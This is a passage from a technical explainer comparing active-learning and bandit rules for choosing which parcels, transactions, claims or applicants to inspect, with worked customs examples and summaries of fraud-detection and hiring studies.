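| A | 7 kg | €300 | 95% | 93%, 97% | 1.4 |
| B | 7 kg | €610 | 48% | 46%, 49% | 2.3 |
| C | 7 kg | €620 | 45% | 43%, 47% | 2.4 |
| D | 1 kg | €100 | 27% | 4%, 80% | 5.8 |
| E | 3 kg | €1,000 | 0.03% | 1%, 1% | 6.7 |
| F | 6 kg | €300 | 88% | 75%, 97% | 1.0 |

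An office that only exploited would open A and F.

*Random sampling* gives every parcel the same chance of being checked, $k/N$ for $k$ checks among $N$ parcels, which is one in three here. The labels then represent all arriving parcels, including those the model has wrongly dismissed. But many of the labels teach the model little, and if fraud is rare, nearly all come from honest parcels.

Random sampling is still hard to beat. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reviews several disappointing results for more elaborate selection rules. When Kholghi and colleagues compared seven rules on environmental sound recordings, margin sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling, was the only one that never did better than random sampling. Kath and colleagues found that a rule based purely on diversity needed as many labels as random sampling. The review recommends comparing any rule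 with repeated runs of random sampling, because reported results for random sampling differ by as much as 13 per cent between studies with the same data and settings.

*Uncertainty sampling* chooses the cases whose outcome the model finds hardest to predict. With two possible outcomes, these are the cases with scores $p$ closest to 0.5, which also have the highest *entropy*,

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

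The office would open parcels B and C. Their declared values differ by only €10, so once officers have opened one, opening the other will teach the model little.

A score near 50 per cent may also be correct. If half of all parcels like B are fraudulent, uncertainty sampling will keep selecting them, even though more labels can't make the prediction any more certain. If fraud is so rare that no score reaches 50 per cent, the scores closest to 50 are the highest ones, so uncertainty sampling selects the same parcels as exploitation.

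Uncertainty sampling also needs a reasonably good starting model, because a poor model's scores are an unreliable guide to what it should learn. *Fermat ProbCover* (2026) notes that many uncertainty-based rules may do no better than random sampling when there are few labels.

*Query by committee* trains several models and requests labels where they disagree. Let $p_1, \dots, p_C$ be the models' scores for a case and $\bar p$ their average. One measure of disagreement is

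$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} H(p_c),$$

the entropy of the average score minus the average entropy of the separate scores. For D, which the three models score at 27, 4 and 80 per cent, it is 0.24. F comes next with 0.04, so the office would open D and F. For B the measure is almost zero, because the models agree that the outcome is uncertain.

But models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake. All three classify E as safe, although none has been trained on a parcel like it.

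*Diversity sampling* ignores the scores and tries to cover the full range of cases. A method called CORESET repeatedly picks the case $x$ with the largest value of

$$\min_{s \in S} \|x - s\|,$$

where $S$ contains the labelled cases and those already in the new batch. It would pick E and then D. The rule depends heavily on how the office measures distance. If €1 counted the same as 1 kg, weight would hardly affect the choice. It also favours oddities, whose labels may reveal nothing about other goods.

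### Combining uncertainty and diversity in BADGE

BADGE (Batch Active learning by Diverse Gradient Embeddings) selects cases that the model is uncertain about and that differ from one another. Ash, Zhang and colleagues designed it for neural networks (*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, 2019), but it also works with the simple parcel model.

BADGE first guesses each parcel's label from its score. A and F get the label "fraud" and the others "honest". It then calculates the *gradient* that each guess would cause, a list of numbers that shows how strongly the label would push each of the model's weights during training. For a parcel with features $x = (w, v)$ and score $p$, the gradient is

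$$\hat g = \begin{cases} p\,x & \text{if the guess is honest,}\\ -(1-p)\,x & \text{if the guess is fraud.}\end{cases}$$

In a neural network, BADGE computes the gradient only for the weights of the last layer, and $x$ is the network's internal representation of the case. The gradient is shorter when the model assigns a high probability to one label, because training on that label would hardly change the weights.

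The gradient is about $(0.95, 1.00)$ for B, $(0.90, 0.99)$ for C and $(-1.08, -0.81)$ for D. The gradients for A, E and F are close to zero.

BADGE then picks a spread of gradients by a procedure called *k-means++ seeding*. It draws one case at random, and draws each later case with probability

$$\frac{d(x)^2}{\sum_{x'} d(x')^2},$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from the gradient of $x$ to the nearest gradient already chosen. If it draws B first, D has a 56 per cent chance of coming next, and A, E and F have about 15 per cent each. C has a chance of about 1 in 5,000, so BADGE almost certainly avoids the near-duplicate that uncertainty sampling would open.

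BADGE can't always avoid picking near-duplicates when there are only two outcomes. A 7 kg parcel worth €590 would be nearly the same as B, but it would score 52 per cent, so its guessed label would be fraud instead of honest. Its gradient would then point in almost the opposite direction from B's, and BADGE would be about as likely to pick it as to pick D.

Ash and colleagues compared BADGE with six other rules on seven datasets, with three kinds of neural network and batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labels. Diversity sampling often did best in early rounds and uncertainty sampling in later ones. BADGE generally did as well as the better of the two. On complex data, CORESET often did worse than random sampling unless the network's design suited the data, because distances in the network's internal representation otherwise meant little.

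Margin sampling did about as well as BADGE in batches of 100 or 1,000 and fell behind only in batches of 10,000. A customs office that explores 20 parcels a week might therefore gain little from BADGE, the more elaborate rule. The datasets were fixed, so the comparison did not test any rule under drift. The researchers' code page, *Batch Active learning by Diverse Gradient Embeddings (BADGE)*, now describes BADGE as an approximation of BAIT, their later and more general method.

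### Confident mistakes

Suppose parcel E is fraudulent because it contains smuggled medicine declared as watches. Exploitation won't find it, because its score is nearly zero. Uncertainty sampling won't find it either, because the model is almost certain that the parcel is honest. An office that divided its budget between these two rules would label parcels with high scores and parcels with scores near 50 per cent, but not E. The model's error would persist unless labels for other parcels happened to correct it, so uncertainty sampling can also produce confirmation bias.

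BADGE has much the same weakness. Ash and colleagues prove that the gradient for the guessed label is never longer than the gradient for the true one, so it gives a conservative estimate of how much the label would change the model. For E, that estimate is far too low. The guess of "honest" gives a gradient of length 0.002, while the true label would give one of 6.3, about 3,000 times as long. E still has a 15 per cent chance of getting into a batch of two. But a real port has thousands of parcels with near-zero gradients, and once BADGE has picked one of them, each of the others has almost no chance of being picked.

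A learner can avoid this by requesting labels at random, with a probability that falls as the model becomes more certain. Let $m$ be the margin, which is $w - v$ in the parcel model. *Active learning for data streams* describes two such formulas, one by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and one by Sculley:

$$P_{\text{CB}} = \frac{b}{b + |m|}, \qquad P_{\text{S}} = e^{-\gamma |m|}.$$

With $b$ and $\gamma$ set to 1, both formulas give B about a 90 per cent chance of a check. For E, whose margin is $-8$, the chance is 11 per cent under Cesa-Bianchi's formula and 0.03 per cent under Sculley's. Both chances are positive, but an office using Sculley's formula would wait about 300 times as long for its first label from a parcel like E.

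Hao and colleagues also estimated how reliable the margin is. If the model has seen few similar cases, the margin has a high variance, and their rule is more likely to request a label. This could help with E, because the model's certainty about it is extrapolated from very different parcels.

### Moving thresholds for drifting streams

Drift makes confident mistakes more common, because predictions that used to be right can become wrong even where the model is confident. *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) adapted uncertainty sampling to this problem. The system requests a label if the probability of the model's predicted outcome is below a threshold $\theta$. It lowers $\theta$ by a small step, such as 1 per cent, after each request, and raises it by the same step after each case that passes without a request. It stops making requests while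 labelling is over budget.

The threshold has to move. If it were fixed at 0.8 and the model became 95 per cent certain about every case, the model would request no more labels, even if fraud changed completely. A threshold that starts at 0.8 and rises by 1 per cent with each case passes 0.95 after 18 cases, so the model starts requesting labels again.

The threshold alone would still favour the least certain cases. Zliobaite and colleagues therefore also multiply the threshold by a new random number for each case, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. With $\theta = 0.8$ and a standard deviation of 0.2, B would have a 96 per cent chance of a check and E an 11 per cent chance. The most uncertain cases still get most of the labels, but any case can be labelled, however confident the model is.

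They found that their strategies responded well to changes anywhere in the data, including those far from the model's dividing line. According to a summary in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, plain uncertainty sampling adapted well to changes near the line, while random sampling handled distant changes better. The best method could depend strongly on the data and the budget.

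Mohamad, Bouchachia and Sayed-Mouchaweh, in *A Bi-Criteria Active Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Data Streams*, object that random requests waste labels and do not adapt to drift. Their method prefers uncertain cases in crowded regions, where one label can stand for many similar cases, and gives more weight to labels from changing regions. They report better results than existing methods on standard artificial and real data. But a new kind of fraud may begin with a few unusual parcels, which a rule that favours crowded regions is likely to miss. Random requests do not have this bias against unusual cases.

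An office can also request more labels when it suspects drift. Krawczyk and colleagues adjust the threshold so that the learner requests more labels when a drift detector gives a warning, and still more when it confirms a change. Castellani and colleagues raise the labelling rate after an alarm, then hold it below normal for a while to stay within the budget.

Both methods depend on the detector, which may miss a change among unchecked cases or raise false alarms. *When to Retrain* (2026) gives some indication of how much such errors can reduce accuracy, although it studies a limited budget for retraining, not for labels. On artificial data with sudden or gradual drift, models that did not also learn from each new case were roughly 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate when retrained on a fixed schedule than when retrained after an alarm. Noise set off the alarms based on an error threshold,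 which used up most of the budget before any drift occurred. Waiting for an alarm worked better only when old patterns returned.

Delayed labels may also lead a learner to request many nearly identical labels, because similar cases keep arriving and still look uncertain while it waits for an answer. Pham and colleagues, also covered in *Active learning for data streams*, simulate the pending labels so that the learner can account for them before making another request.

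### An early test on card payments

Whether active learning helps find fraud depends partly on how many frauds its queries uncover. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Carcillo and colleagues, tested this in 2018 on 12 million transactions from 60 days. In the main comparison, a random forest scored about 200,000 transactions a day, and the simulated investigators could check 100 of them.

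The baseline rule used all 100 checks on the highest-scoring transactions. The exploring rules used 95 that way and the other five on transactions chosen at random, by uncertainty, by a mixture of the two, or with an outlier method. The researchers ran each rule 20 times and measured the share of fraud among the 100 highest-scoring transactions.

None of the exploring rules beat the baseline on this measure, and the random and outlier-based ones did significantly worse. The best result came from using all 100 checks on the highest-scoring transactions and adding 1,000 random unchecked transactions to the training data each day, labelled as genuine. Only about 0.2 per cent of transactions were fraudulent, so about two of each day's 1,000 labels would be wrong. This method raised precision by 5.84 per cent, probably because it reduced the selection bias in the training data. In a further test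 that counted fraudulent cards instead of transactions, exploration again did not improve the results.

Carcillo and colleagues attribute the poor results of exploration to the rarity of fraud and the small number of exploratory checks. Five random checks a day for 60 days make 300 checks, which would uncover 0.6 frauds on average. So few checks were unlikely to reveal a new type of fraud, and the period left little time to benefit from finding one. The experiment is good evidence against making five random checks a day to improve results within two months, but it provides little evidence about larger exploration shares or longer periods.

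### Recent work on scarce labels

In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed methods for very small labelling budgets and paid more attention to when a label is worth requesting. *SiameseDuo++* (2025) trains neural networks on drifting streams with budgets as low as 1 per cent of arriving cases, a rate within the usual range for customs inspection.

*WISE-ATTA* (2026) considers a model that must adapt to a long stream while requesting labels for only a fraction $r$ of its batches. With $r = 0.05$ and 1,000 batches, it could request 50 labels, one per chosen batch. One part of the method decides which batches to request a label for and paces the requests, and another uses signs of drift to choose which case in the batch to label. An insurer or auditor might be able to save checks for later in this way, but a customs office with a fixed weekly quota can't.

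*Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (Goebel and Solow, 2025) also plans over a fixed period, a growing season. A grower has daily weather data and several existing models of how a crop develops, but each measurement of a plant is expensive. Unlabelled weather records from earlier seasons show how the models' predictions typically behave over a season, and the method uses this knowledge to decide when to measure. On data from a crop simulator and from several grape varieties, it significantly outperformed both evenly spaced measurements and earlier methods that ignored such knowledge.

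Labels that have already revealed mistakes can guide later requests. Pyeon and colleagues, whose method searches for drift in small regions, choose places for further labels with probability proportional to the square of the model's past error there. If officers happen to open E and find fraud, the error is almost 1. If they open B and find it honest, the error is 0.48 and its square about 0.23. The neighbourhood of E would therefore get more than four times as many follow-up checks as that of B, but only after officers had opened E. Uncertainty sampling would instead favour the neighbourhood of B.

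### What a label earns

Researchers in active learning also write about exploration and exploitation, but they often mean something different. *Fermat ProbCover* describes covering the range of cases as exploration and querying uncertain ones as exploitation. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021) calls active learning itself exploration, and uses exploitation to mean letting a model label the cases it is confident about. None of these choices depends on what checking a case earns.

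The six parcels show what each rule gives up. If every score were correct, two checks under each rule would find, on average, the following number of frauds.

| Rule | Parcels opened | Expected frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | A and F | 1.83 |
| Query by committee | D and F | 1.15 |
| Random sampling | Any two | 1.01 |
| Uncertainty sampling | B and C | 0.93 |
| BADGE, if it draws B and then D | B and D | 0.74 |
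| Diversity sampling | E and D | 0.27 |

The last figure is too low if E is fraudulent. An office that explores can't fully trust such estimates, because they come from the scores it wants to test.

The gap can be much wider with real data. In the records that Carcillo and colleagues used, 62 per cent of cards with scores above 0.99 were fraudulent, compared with 0.35 per cent of those with scores between 0.49 and 0.51. Moving five checks a day from the highest-scoring cards to the most uncertain ones would reduce the number of frauds detected by about three a day.

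Standard active learning does not count this loss. *QueryMarket* (2026) compares a label's estimated usefulness with its price, under a budget that renews over time. But that price is known before the purchase, while the return on an inspection depends on what officers find. BADGE has no term for revenue, so it treats two parcels with the same gradient as equally useful, even if one would bring in €5 of unpaid duty and the other €5,000. Kim and colleagues therefore adapted it to customs in two rules, bATE and gATE.

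## Bandit rules: earning and learning with the same choice

Bandit rules choose checks for both reward and information, with the goal of collecting as much reward as possible over many choices. They need to explore because each choice reveals only the chosen option's result, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls *bandit feedback*. With *full information*, each choice would also reveal the rewards of the other options, so exploration would be unnecessary.

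### Three rules for two groups

Suppose a customs office has checked group A 100 times and found 20 frauds, and has checked group B four times and found none, although B's true fraud rate is 40 per cent. If the office always checks the group with the higher estimated fraud rate, it will never check B again.

*Epsilon-greedy* is the simplest remedy. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the office picks a group at random, and otherwise it picks the group with the higher estimate. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, B gets one check in 20. The rule works with any model, and no group's selection probability falls to zero. But it doesn't adjust for how much the office already knows. Half of the random checks go to A, where they add little information, and B would still get one check in 20 after a thousand clean results.

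An *upper-confidence rule* adds a bonus to each estimate for scarce data. Lai and Robbins introduced the idea in 1985, and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published the standard formula in 2002. If group $i$ has had $n_i$ of the $t$ checks so far, and a share $\hat p_i$ of them found fraud, its index is

$$\hat p_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}.$$

The index is $0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50$ for A and $0 + 1.52 = 1.52$ for B, so the office checks B.

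The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of $n$ results falls at least $b$ below the true rate with probability at most $e^{-2nb^2}$. If $b$ is the bonus, this bound is $t^{-4}$, which here is less than one in 100 million. The index is therefore almost certainly above the true rate. A fraud rate cannot exceed 1, so an index of 1.52 means that four checks are too few to rule out even a rate of 1 by this strict standard.

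Each check on B shrinks its bonus. If every check came back clean, the office would check B 34 more times before returning to A. If B were honest, the office would miss about seven frauds that it would have found by checking A instead. If B's fraud rate is 40 per cent, a run of 34 clean checks is practically impossible, and the office will soon find the fraud.

*Thompson sampling* replaces the bonus with a random draw. If the office initially considers every fraud rate equally likely, its beliefs after $s$ frauds in $n$ checks follow the distribution $\text{Beta}(s+1,\, n-s+1)$. That gives $\text{Beta}(21, 81)$ for A and $\text{Beta}(1, 5)$ for B. The office draws one possible rate from each distribution and checks the group with the higher draw. B's draw exceeds any value $x$ with probability $(1-x)^5$. Averaging this over A's distribution gives the chance that the office checks B:

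$$\prod_{i=0}^{4}\frac{81+i}{102+i} \approx 0.32.$$

If the next check on B finds fraud, the chance rises to 64 per cent. If ten more checks on B are clean, it falls to 4 per cent. Exploration therefore fades as evidence against B builds up, and no one has to set its rate.

### How long an optimal rule would persist

Wei's optimal policy applies to a single group with an unknown success rate. If A's rate is known to be 20 per cent and each later check counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, this policy would drop B after at most eight further clean checks, compared with 34 under the upper-confidence rule. The standard bonus has to work for any rates and any length of time, so it explores more than an office with a limited horizon would want.

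Wei's policy involves no randomness. To calculate the value of continuing, the office assumes it will know the true rate after a large number of observations, such as 1,000, and works backwards from there one observation at a time.

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, extended the policy to cases with features. If the features can take only a few values, the best policy runs a separate copy of the one-group rule for each combination. Otherwise, a classifier and bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the training data) supply the rule's inputs, which are the estimated rate and the number of observations behind it. In experiments on artificial and real data, the separate rules, without any tuning, consistently earned more than the alternatives. The general version was less sensitive to parameter settings than the alternatives were.

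### Features in place of groups

An office with thousands of importers and product codes can't check every combination even four times. In a contextual bandit, a model of the features spreads what one label teaches to similar cases, and the uncertainty also depends on the features. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, use the score

$$\hat P(Y=1 \mid x) + \alpha\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^{\top} V^{-1} (x-\bar x)}, \qquad V = \sum_j (x_j-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)^{\top},$$

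where $\bar x$ is the average case and the sum runs over the training data. They set $\alpha$ to 1.96. The bonus is large for a case that differs from the average, especially in a feature that hardly varies in the training data.

In the earlier sample of 100 parcels, half weigh 9 kg and half 11 kg. Each parcel is 1 kg from the average, so $V$ is 100. An 11 kg parcel gets a bonus of 0.2 and a 50 kg parcel gets 7.8. If half the parcels had weighed 5 kg and half 55 kg, the bonus for 50 kg would be only 0.16. The expression under the square root also appears in the formula for leverage, so the bonus is largest for cases whose labels would change the model most.

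Thompson sampling also works when cases are described by features. The office draws a complete set of weights from its current beliefs, scores every case with them, and checks the highest.

### Card fraud when fraudsters adapt

In *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, Soemers, Brys and colleagues (2018) use a decision tree to group transactions with similar expected rewards. Each leaf of the tree is an option, or *arm*, because treating every transaction as a separate arm would soon create far too many. Checking a transaction earns its amount if it is fraudulent and nothing otherwise.

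The system chooses among the leaves using a bootstrap form of Thompson sampling. It keeps a set of models, for example 100, and updates each one on each new label with a probability of one half, so their predictions gradually diverge. For every check, the system picks one model at random and follows its highest prediction, so differences between the models lead to exploration.

Every node of the tree has its own weights, and a prediction adds up the weights on the path from the root to the leaf. Nodes near the root get labels from many leaves and learn general patterns quickly, while those near the leaves learn exceptions more slowly. A second version also splits crowded leaves, using the tree's own predictions as labels.

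The real data covered 284,807 transactions over 48 hours, 492 of them fraudulent, and investigators could check one transaction every 800 seconds. Soemers and colleagues also used a simulator in which fraudsters adapt. When an investigator catches a fraudulent card, the simulator bans it and creates a new fraudster, while undetected fraudsters continue. Over time, the remaining fraud is the kind the system misses. They generated 25 datasets against each of five methods and tested every method on all 125. The table shows the share of checks that found fraud.

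| Method | Real transactions | Adapting fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of leaf | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of trees) | 37.6% | 8.3% |
| Random forest | 45.5% | 5.4% |
| Bandit | 66.9% | 39.1% |
| Bandit with extra splits | 72.4% | 38.1% |

The bandit's lead is large, but exploration may not be the main reason for it. XGBoost and the random forest were trained in advance and did not learn from the checks, while the bandit learned from each label immediately. Soemers and colleagues did not test a version that updated just as quickly but always followed its best estimate, so the results do not separate the benefit of exploring from the benefit of updating.

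### Choosing whom to interview

*Hiring as Exploration* does make that separation. It uses 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis at a large American company. Recruiters there reject about 95 per cent of applicants based on their résumés, and the company learns whether it would hire an applicant only for those it interviews.

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then simulated two ways of choosing interviewees from January 2018 to April 2019. The supervised version picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring version added the bonus described above. Both started from the same model and retrained after every 100 applicants.

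| Who chooses | Estimated share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the company had interviewed only some of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred the rest from interviewed applicants with similar features. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed good or bad signs missing from the data. However, the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those picked by strict recruiters did no better than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that such signs mattered little.

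The exploring model chose applicants who were more likely to be hired and came from more varied backgrounds than those the recruiters chose. The hiring rate among its choices was about five percentage points lower than among the supervised model's. But among applicants the company had interviewed, the exploring model did slightly better. When each model picked its top quarter, the company had hired 14 per cent of those chosen only by the exploring model and 10 per cent of those chosen only by the supervised one.

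The exploring model gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger bonuses on average because they made up only 13 per cent of the pool and tended to have less common features. It was not designed to increase diversity. A supervised model with a quota that matched the applicant pool did much worse, with an estimated hiring rate of about 10 per cent.

The researchers saw no evidence that either model learned during the 16 months. One reason is that a model could retrain only on applicants whom both it and the recruiters had selected. If the model chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, the model got five labels. It therefore stayed uncertain about theatre graduates and kept choosing them. The study shows what was lost by using the bonus over those months, but gave the bonus little chance to improve later choices.

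To look for a longer-term benefit, Li and colleagues simulated drift. In one simulation, Black applicants' chances of being hired if interviewed rose during 2018 until all of them would have been hired. The exploring model detected the change quickly. The supervised model took much longer because it rarely selected anyone from the group. In the opposite simulation, where a minority group's chances fell, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it selected after detecting the change.

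### Fifty groups of insurance claims

Thompson sampling can earn well while learning little about the cases it avoids. Revelas and colleagues showed this with simulated claims that have a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1. The true probability of fraud falls from 50 per cent at $x = 0$ to about 0.25 per cent at $x = 1$, following

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,x^2+5x^3}}.$$

The simulation divided the claims into 50 equal groups, and Thompson sampling started with no information about any of them. At each of 1,000 steps, 100 claims arrived and the insurer investigated one. The simulation was repeated 50 times.

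The insurer soon learned which groups had high fraud rates, but its estimates for the low-rate groups were still poor after 1,000 investigations, and further investigations did not fix them. It avoided a group after a few clean results, and with so few results its starting belief still dominated the estimate. For example, after five clean results the estimate is one in seven, or 14 per cent, even if the true rate is 0.25 per cent.

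This hardly matters to an insurer that only wants to find fraud, because it only needs to know that the group is worse than others. But it does matter if the insurer uses the estimates for other purposes, such as setting prices or reporting how much fraud it misses.

Their own randomised rule, which selects claims in proportion to predicted risk, learned the whole curve despite starting from the wrong assumption that fraud rises with $x$. But it was given the curve's formula and had to estimate only one number in it, while Thompson sampling had to estimate 50 separate rates. A contextual version of Thompson sampling could have used the same formula, so the experiment mainly shows the disadvantage of treating similar groups as unrelated.

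### Letting a bandit choose the rule

An organisation that can't decide between selection rules can treat the rules as arms of a bandit. Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, propose CAFDA, a method that does this for payments. They argue that European data-protection law requires a person to verify a suspected fraud before the firm acts against the customer. The aim should therefore be to send investigators as many real frauds as possible, and a better classifier is useful only if it helps do this.

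CAFDA starts with five rules and gives each a 20 per cent chance of making the next choice. Two pick the case with the highest score, one using the original model and the other using a model that retrains after each check. A third picks at random, and the last two are active-learning methods. If the chosen rule finds fraud, CAFDA multiplies its probability by 1.2, and if not, by 0.8. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Finding fraud on the first check would raise the rule's chance from 20 to 23 per cent, and finding none would lower it to 17 per cent. Fixed limits keep any rule from taking over or disappearing.

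With these settings, a rule's probability grows in the long run, before rescaling, only if more than 55 per cent of its checks find fraud. If even the best rule finds fraud in a smaller share of its checks, it loses probability whenever CAFDA uses it often, and weaker rules keep getting checks.

Marfaing and Garcia tested CAFDA on three datasets where 0.17 to 7.2 per cent of cases were anomalies. CAFDA found about as many anomalies as the two rules that always picked the highest-scoring case, though the one that also retrained did slightly better on card transactions. Pure active learning found fewer, and using it for only the first 100 checks did not improve later results either.

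The card dataset has the same number of transactions as the real one that Soemers and colleagues used, so exploration is less likely to explain much of their bandit's lead there. But Marfaing and Garcia ran a different test, letting each rule choose from the whole pool at any time and counting frauds rather than money. A fixed pool also contains no new fraud for exploration to discover, so their result is little evidence of how well exploration works when fraudsters adapt.

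Zeng, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Ensemble Active Learning by Contextual Bandits for AI Incubation in Manufacturing*, instead reward choosing products whose labels the model would have predicted wrongly. Their method, CBEAL, decides which products from a production line an expert should label. Some of its rules select products near the model's dividing line, and others select products in regions with little data. A contextual bandit combines the rules' votes and gives more weight to rules whose choices earn the reward.

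In the earlier example, parcel A has a fraud score of 95 per cent. If officers opened it and found fraud, CAFDA would reward the rule that picked it, but CBEAL would not, because the model had already predicted the fraud. Both would reward the rule that picked parcel E, which contains smuggled medicine but has a score near zero. Zeng and colleagues report that CBEAL worked well in a simulation and in a case study of 3D printing. Because CBEAL's reward does not depend on revenue, it could help a customs office choose the inspections it sets aside for exploration, but not the rest.

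### Late labels and large batches

Standard bandit rules assume that each result arrives before the next choice. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) gives each reward a random delay, so the learner has to choose while earlier results are still missing. A large batch has the same effect, because the office must choose every item before it sees any labels.

Suppose the office in the two-group example has to choose its next 100 checks all at once. If A's rate is 20 per cent, the expected results are as follows.

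| Rule | Checks on A | Checks on B | Frauds found if B's rate is 40% | Frauds found if B is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 95 | 5 | 21 | 19 |
| Thompson sampling | 68 | 32 | 26 | 14 |
| Upper confidence | 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |

The upper-confidence rule puts the whole batch on B, because its index for B doesn't change until labels arrive. The office can limit this by counting each planned check as already done, which shrinks the bonus as the batch fills. The rule would then switch to A after 34 checks on B. Thompson sampling spreads its checks without this adjustment, because it makes a new draw for each one.

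If labels take weeks to arrive, a firm may train the bandit on a faster substitute. Lee (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, describes this problem at the company Thumbtack, which uses contextual bandits to choose marketing messages. Thumbtack wants customers to make a purchase or booking (a *conversion*), but learns whether they did only weeks later. Lee recommends testing, before trusting any reported gain, whether improving the substitute reward also improves conversions and whether the substitute gives the bandit enough information to find the best policy.

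Two substitute rewards may look equally good in a single estimate from past data, but a live bandit will learn faster from the one that gives a signal more often. An insurer might similarly replace "proved fraudulent" with "referred to a specialist", which it knows within days. The bandit would then learn which claims get referred, which helps only if referrals track fraud closely.

### Rare fraud and misleading uncertainty

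The standard upper-confidence bonus is far too large when fraud is rare. Suppose an office has made 10,000 checks in each of two groups and found 20 frauds in one and 40 in the other. The estimates differ by 0.2 percentage points, but each group's bonus is about 4.5 points, so the office would keep dividing its checks almost equally. Thompson sampling would already choose the better group more than 99 per cent of the time, because the distributions it samples from reflect how little the results vary. Some upper-confidence formulas also account for this variation and give much smaller bonuses.

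Thompson sampling also has difficulty with rare fraud, because of its starting beliefs. An office that considers every fraud rate equally likely expects half of a new importer's parcels to be fraudulent. If the best known group has a rate of 0.4 per cent, the office would need about 170 clean checks on the importer before its draw fell below that rate half the time. A port with hundreds of new importers a month could use up its whole inspection budget this way. If the office instead started from $\text{Beta}(1, 250)$, with an average of 0.4 per cent, a new importer would have a 37 per cent chance of beating the known group at the first draw.

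Drift can make a previously accurate measure of uncertainty wrong. Suppose 1,000 checks of group B find no fraud, and then B becomes a smuggling route. Thompson sampling treats the old results as evidence about the present, so it will almost never check B again. The upper-confidence rule would return to B only after nearly 500 million checks in total. Epsilon-greedy would still give B one check in 20 and would soon find the fraud. Bandit rules designed for changing conditions avoid this problem by giving old results less weight.

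With features, the measure of uncertainty also depends on the model. Bootstrapped models may all wrongly predict that an unfamiliar parcel is safe, as the committee of models did with parcel E. The bonus that Li and colleagues use would be larger for E because E is unusual, but it also rises for unusual features that have nothing to do with fraud. If a feature never varies in the training data, such as an indicator for a new importer, $V$ has no inverse and the bonus is undefined. Analysts usually add a small constant to $V$, and that constant then determines the size of a new importer's bonus.

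The choice of features can change the selection considerably. Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model but kept the applicants and the company's past decisions the same. The Asian share of those selected rose from 43 to 63 per cent, and the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24 to 14 per cent. With race in the data, Asian applicants shared a very common feature and got small bonuses. Without it, their less common education and work histories made them look unusual.

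## Customs inspection: a simulation of exploration on years of import records

To compare selection rules on past records, an analyst needs to know what each rule would have found. Ordinary customs records can't show this, because a new rule would pick some items that officers never inspected. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using import records from three African countries whose customs offices had inspected nearly everything. They could hide the inspection results, let a rule choose items week by week, and reveal only the results for the items it chose. Few countries could supply such data, and *GraphFC* (2023), a later study of customs fraud with few labels, describes inspection rates above 90 per cent as rare.

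Confidentiality agreements keep the countries anonymous, so the study calls them M, N and T.

| Country | Years | Declarations | Importers | Tariff codes | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2013–2016 | 0.42 million | 41,000 | 1,900 | 1.6% |
| N | 2013–2017 | 1.93 million | 165,000 | 6,000 | 4.1% |
| T | 2015–2019 | 4.17 million | 133,000 | 13,400 | 8.2% |

All three customs offices planned to inspect less, and the simulation reproduces this reduction. The model starts with one month of labelled declarations and retrains every week. The inspection rate falls from 100 per cent by ten percentage points a week until it reaches 10 per cent, where it stays for the remaining years. Even a rule that only exploits therefore starts with a broad set of labels, equivalent to about nine weeks of complete inspection.

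Fraud rates and prices change from week to week, so Kim and colleagues divide each result by the best one achievable with the same number of inspections. For revenue, the best result is the extra duty that a perfect selector would have collected. For precision, it is the share of inspections in which a perfect selector would have found fraud. If 2 per cent of items are fraudulent and officers inspect 10 per cent, that share is 20 per cent, so a rule that finds fraud in 18 per cent of its inspections scores 0.9.

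The average fraud rate was below 10 per cent in all three countries, so a perfect selector could usually catch all the fraud. A revenue score of 0.6 therefore roughly means that the rule recovered 60 per cent of all evaded duty. A rule that picks a tenth of items at random should score about 0.1.

### DATE, the exploiting model

The simulated offices use a model called DATE (Dual Attentive Tree-aware Embedding) for exploitation. It combines decision trees with a neural network. The World Customs Organization (WCO, 2020), which helped to develop DATE, compares it to the head of a targeting centre who receives reports from 100 analysts, which represent the trees, and gives most weight to those who specialise in the goods and importer being assessed. DATE estimates both the probability of fraud and the extra duty an inspection would bring in. In the simulation, exploitation means selecting the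 items with the highest fraud probability, although the main measure of success is revenue.

DATE had done very well in a conventional test. Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) reported in *DATE* that when the model selected 1 per cent of items for inspection, 92.7 per cent of them were fraudulent, compared with 2.24 per cent of all test items. Those inspections found 49.3 per cent of the evaded revenue. But in that test the model trained once on earlier records and never had to learn from its own selections.

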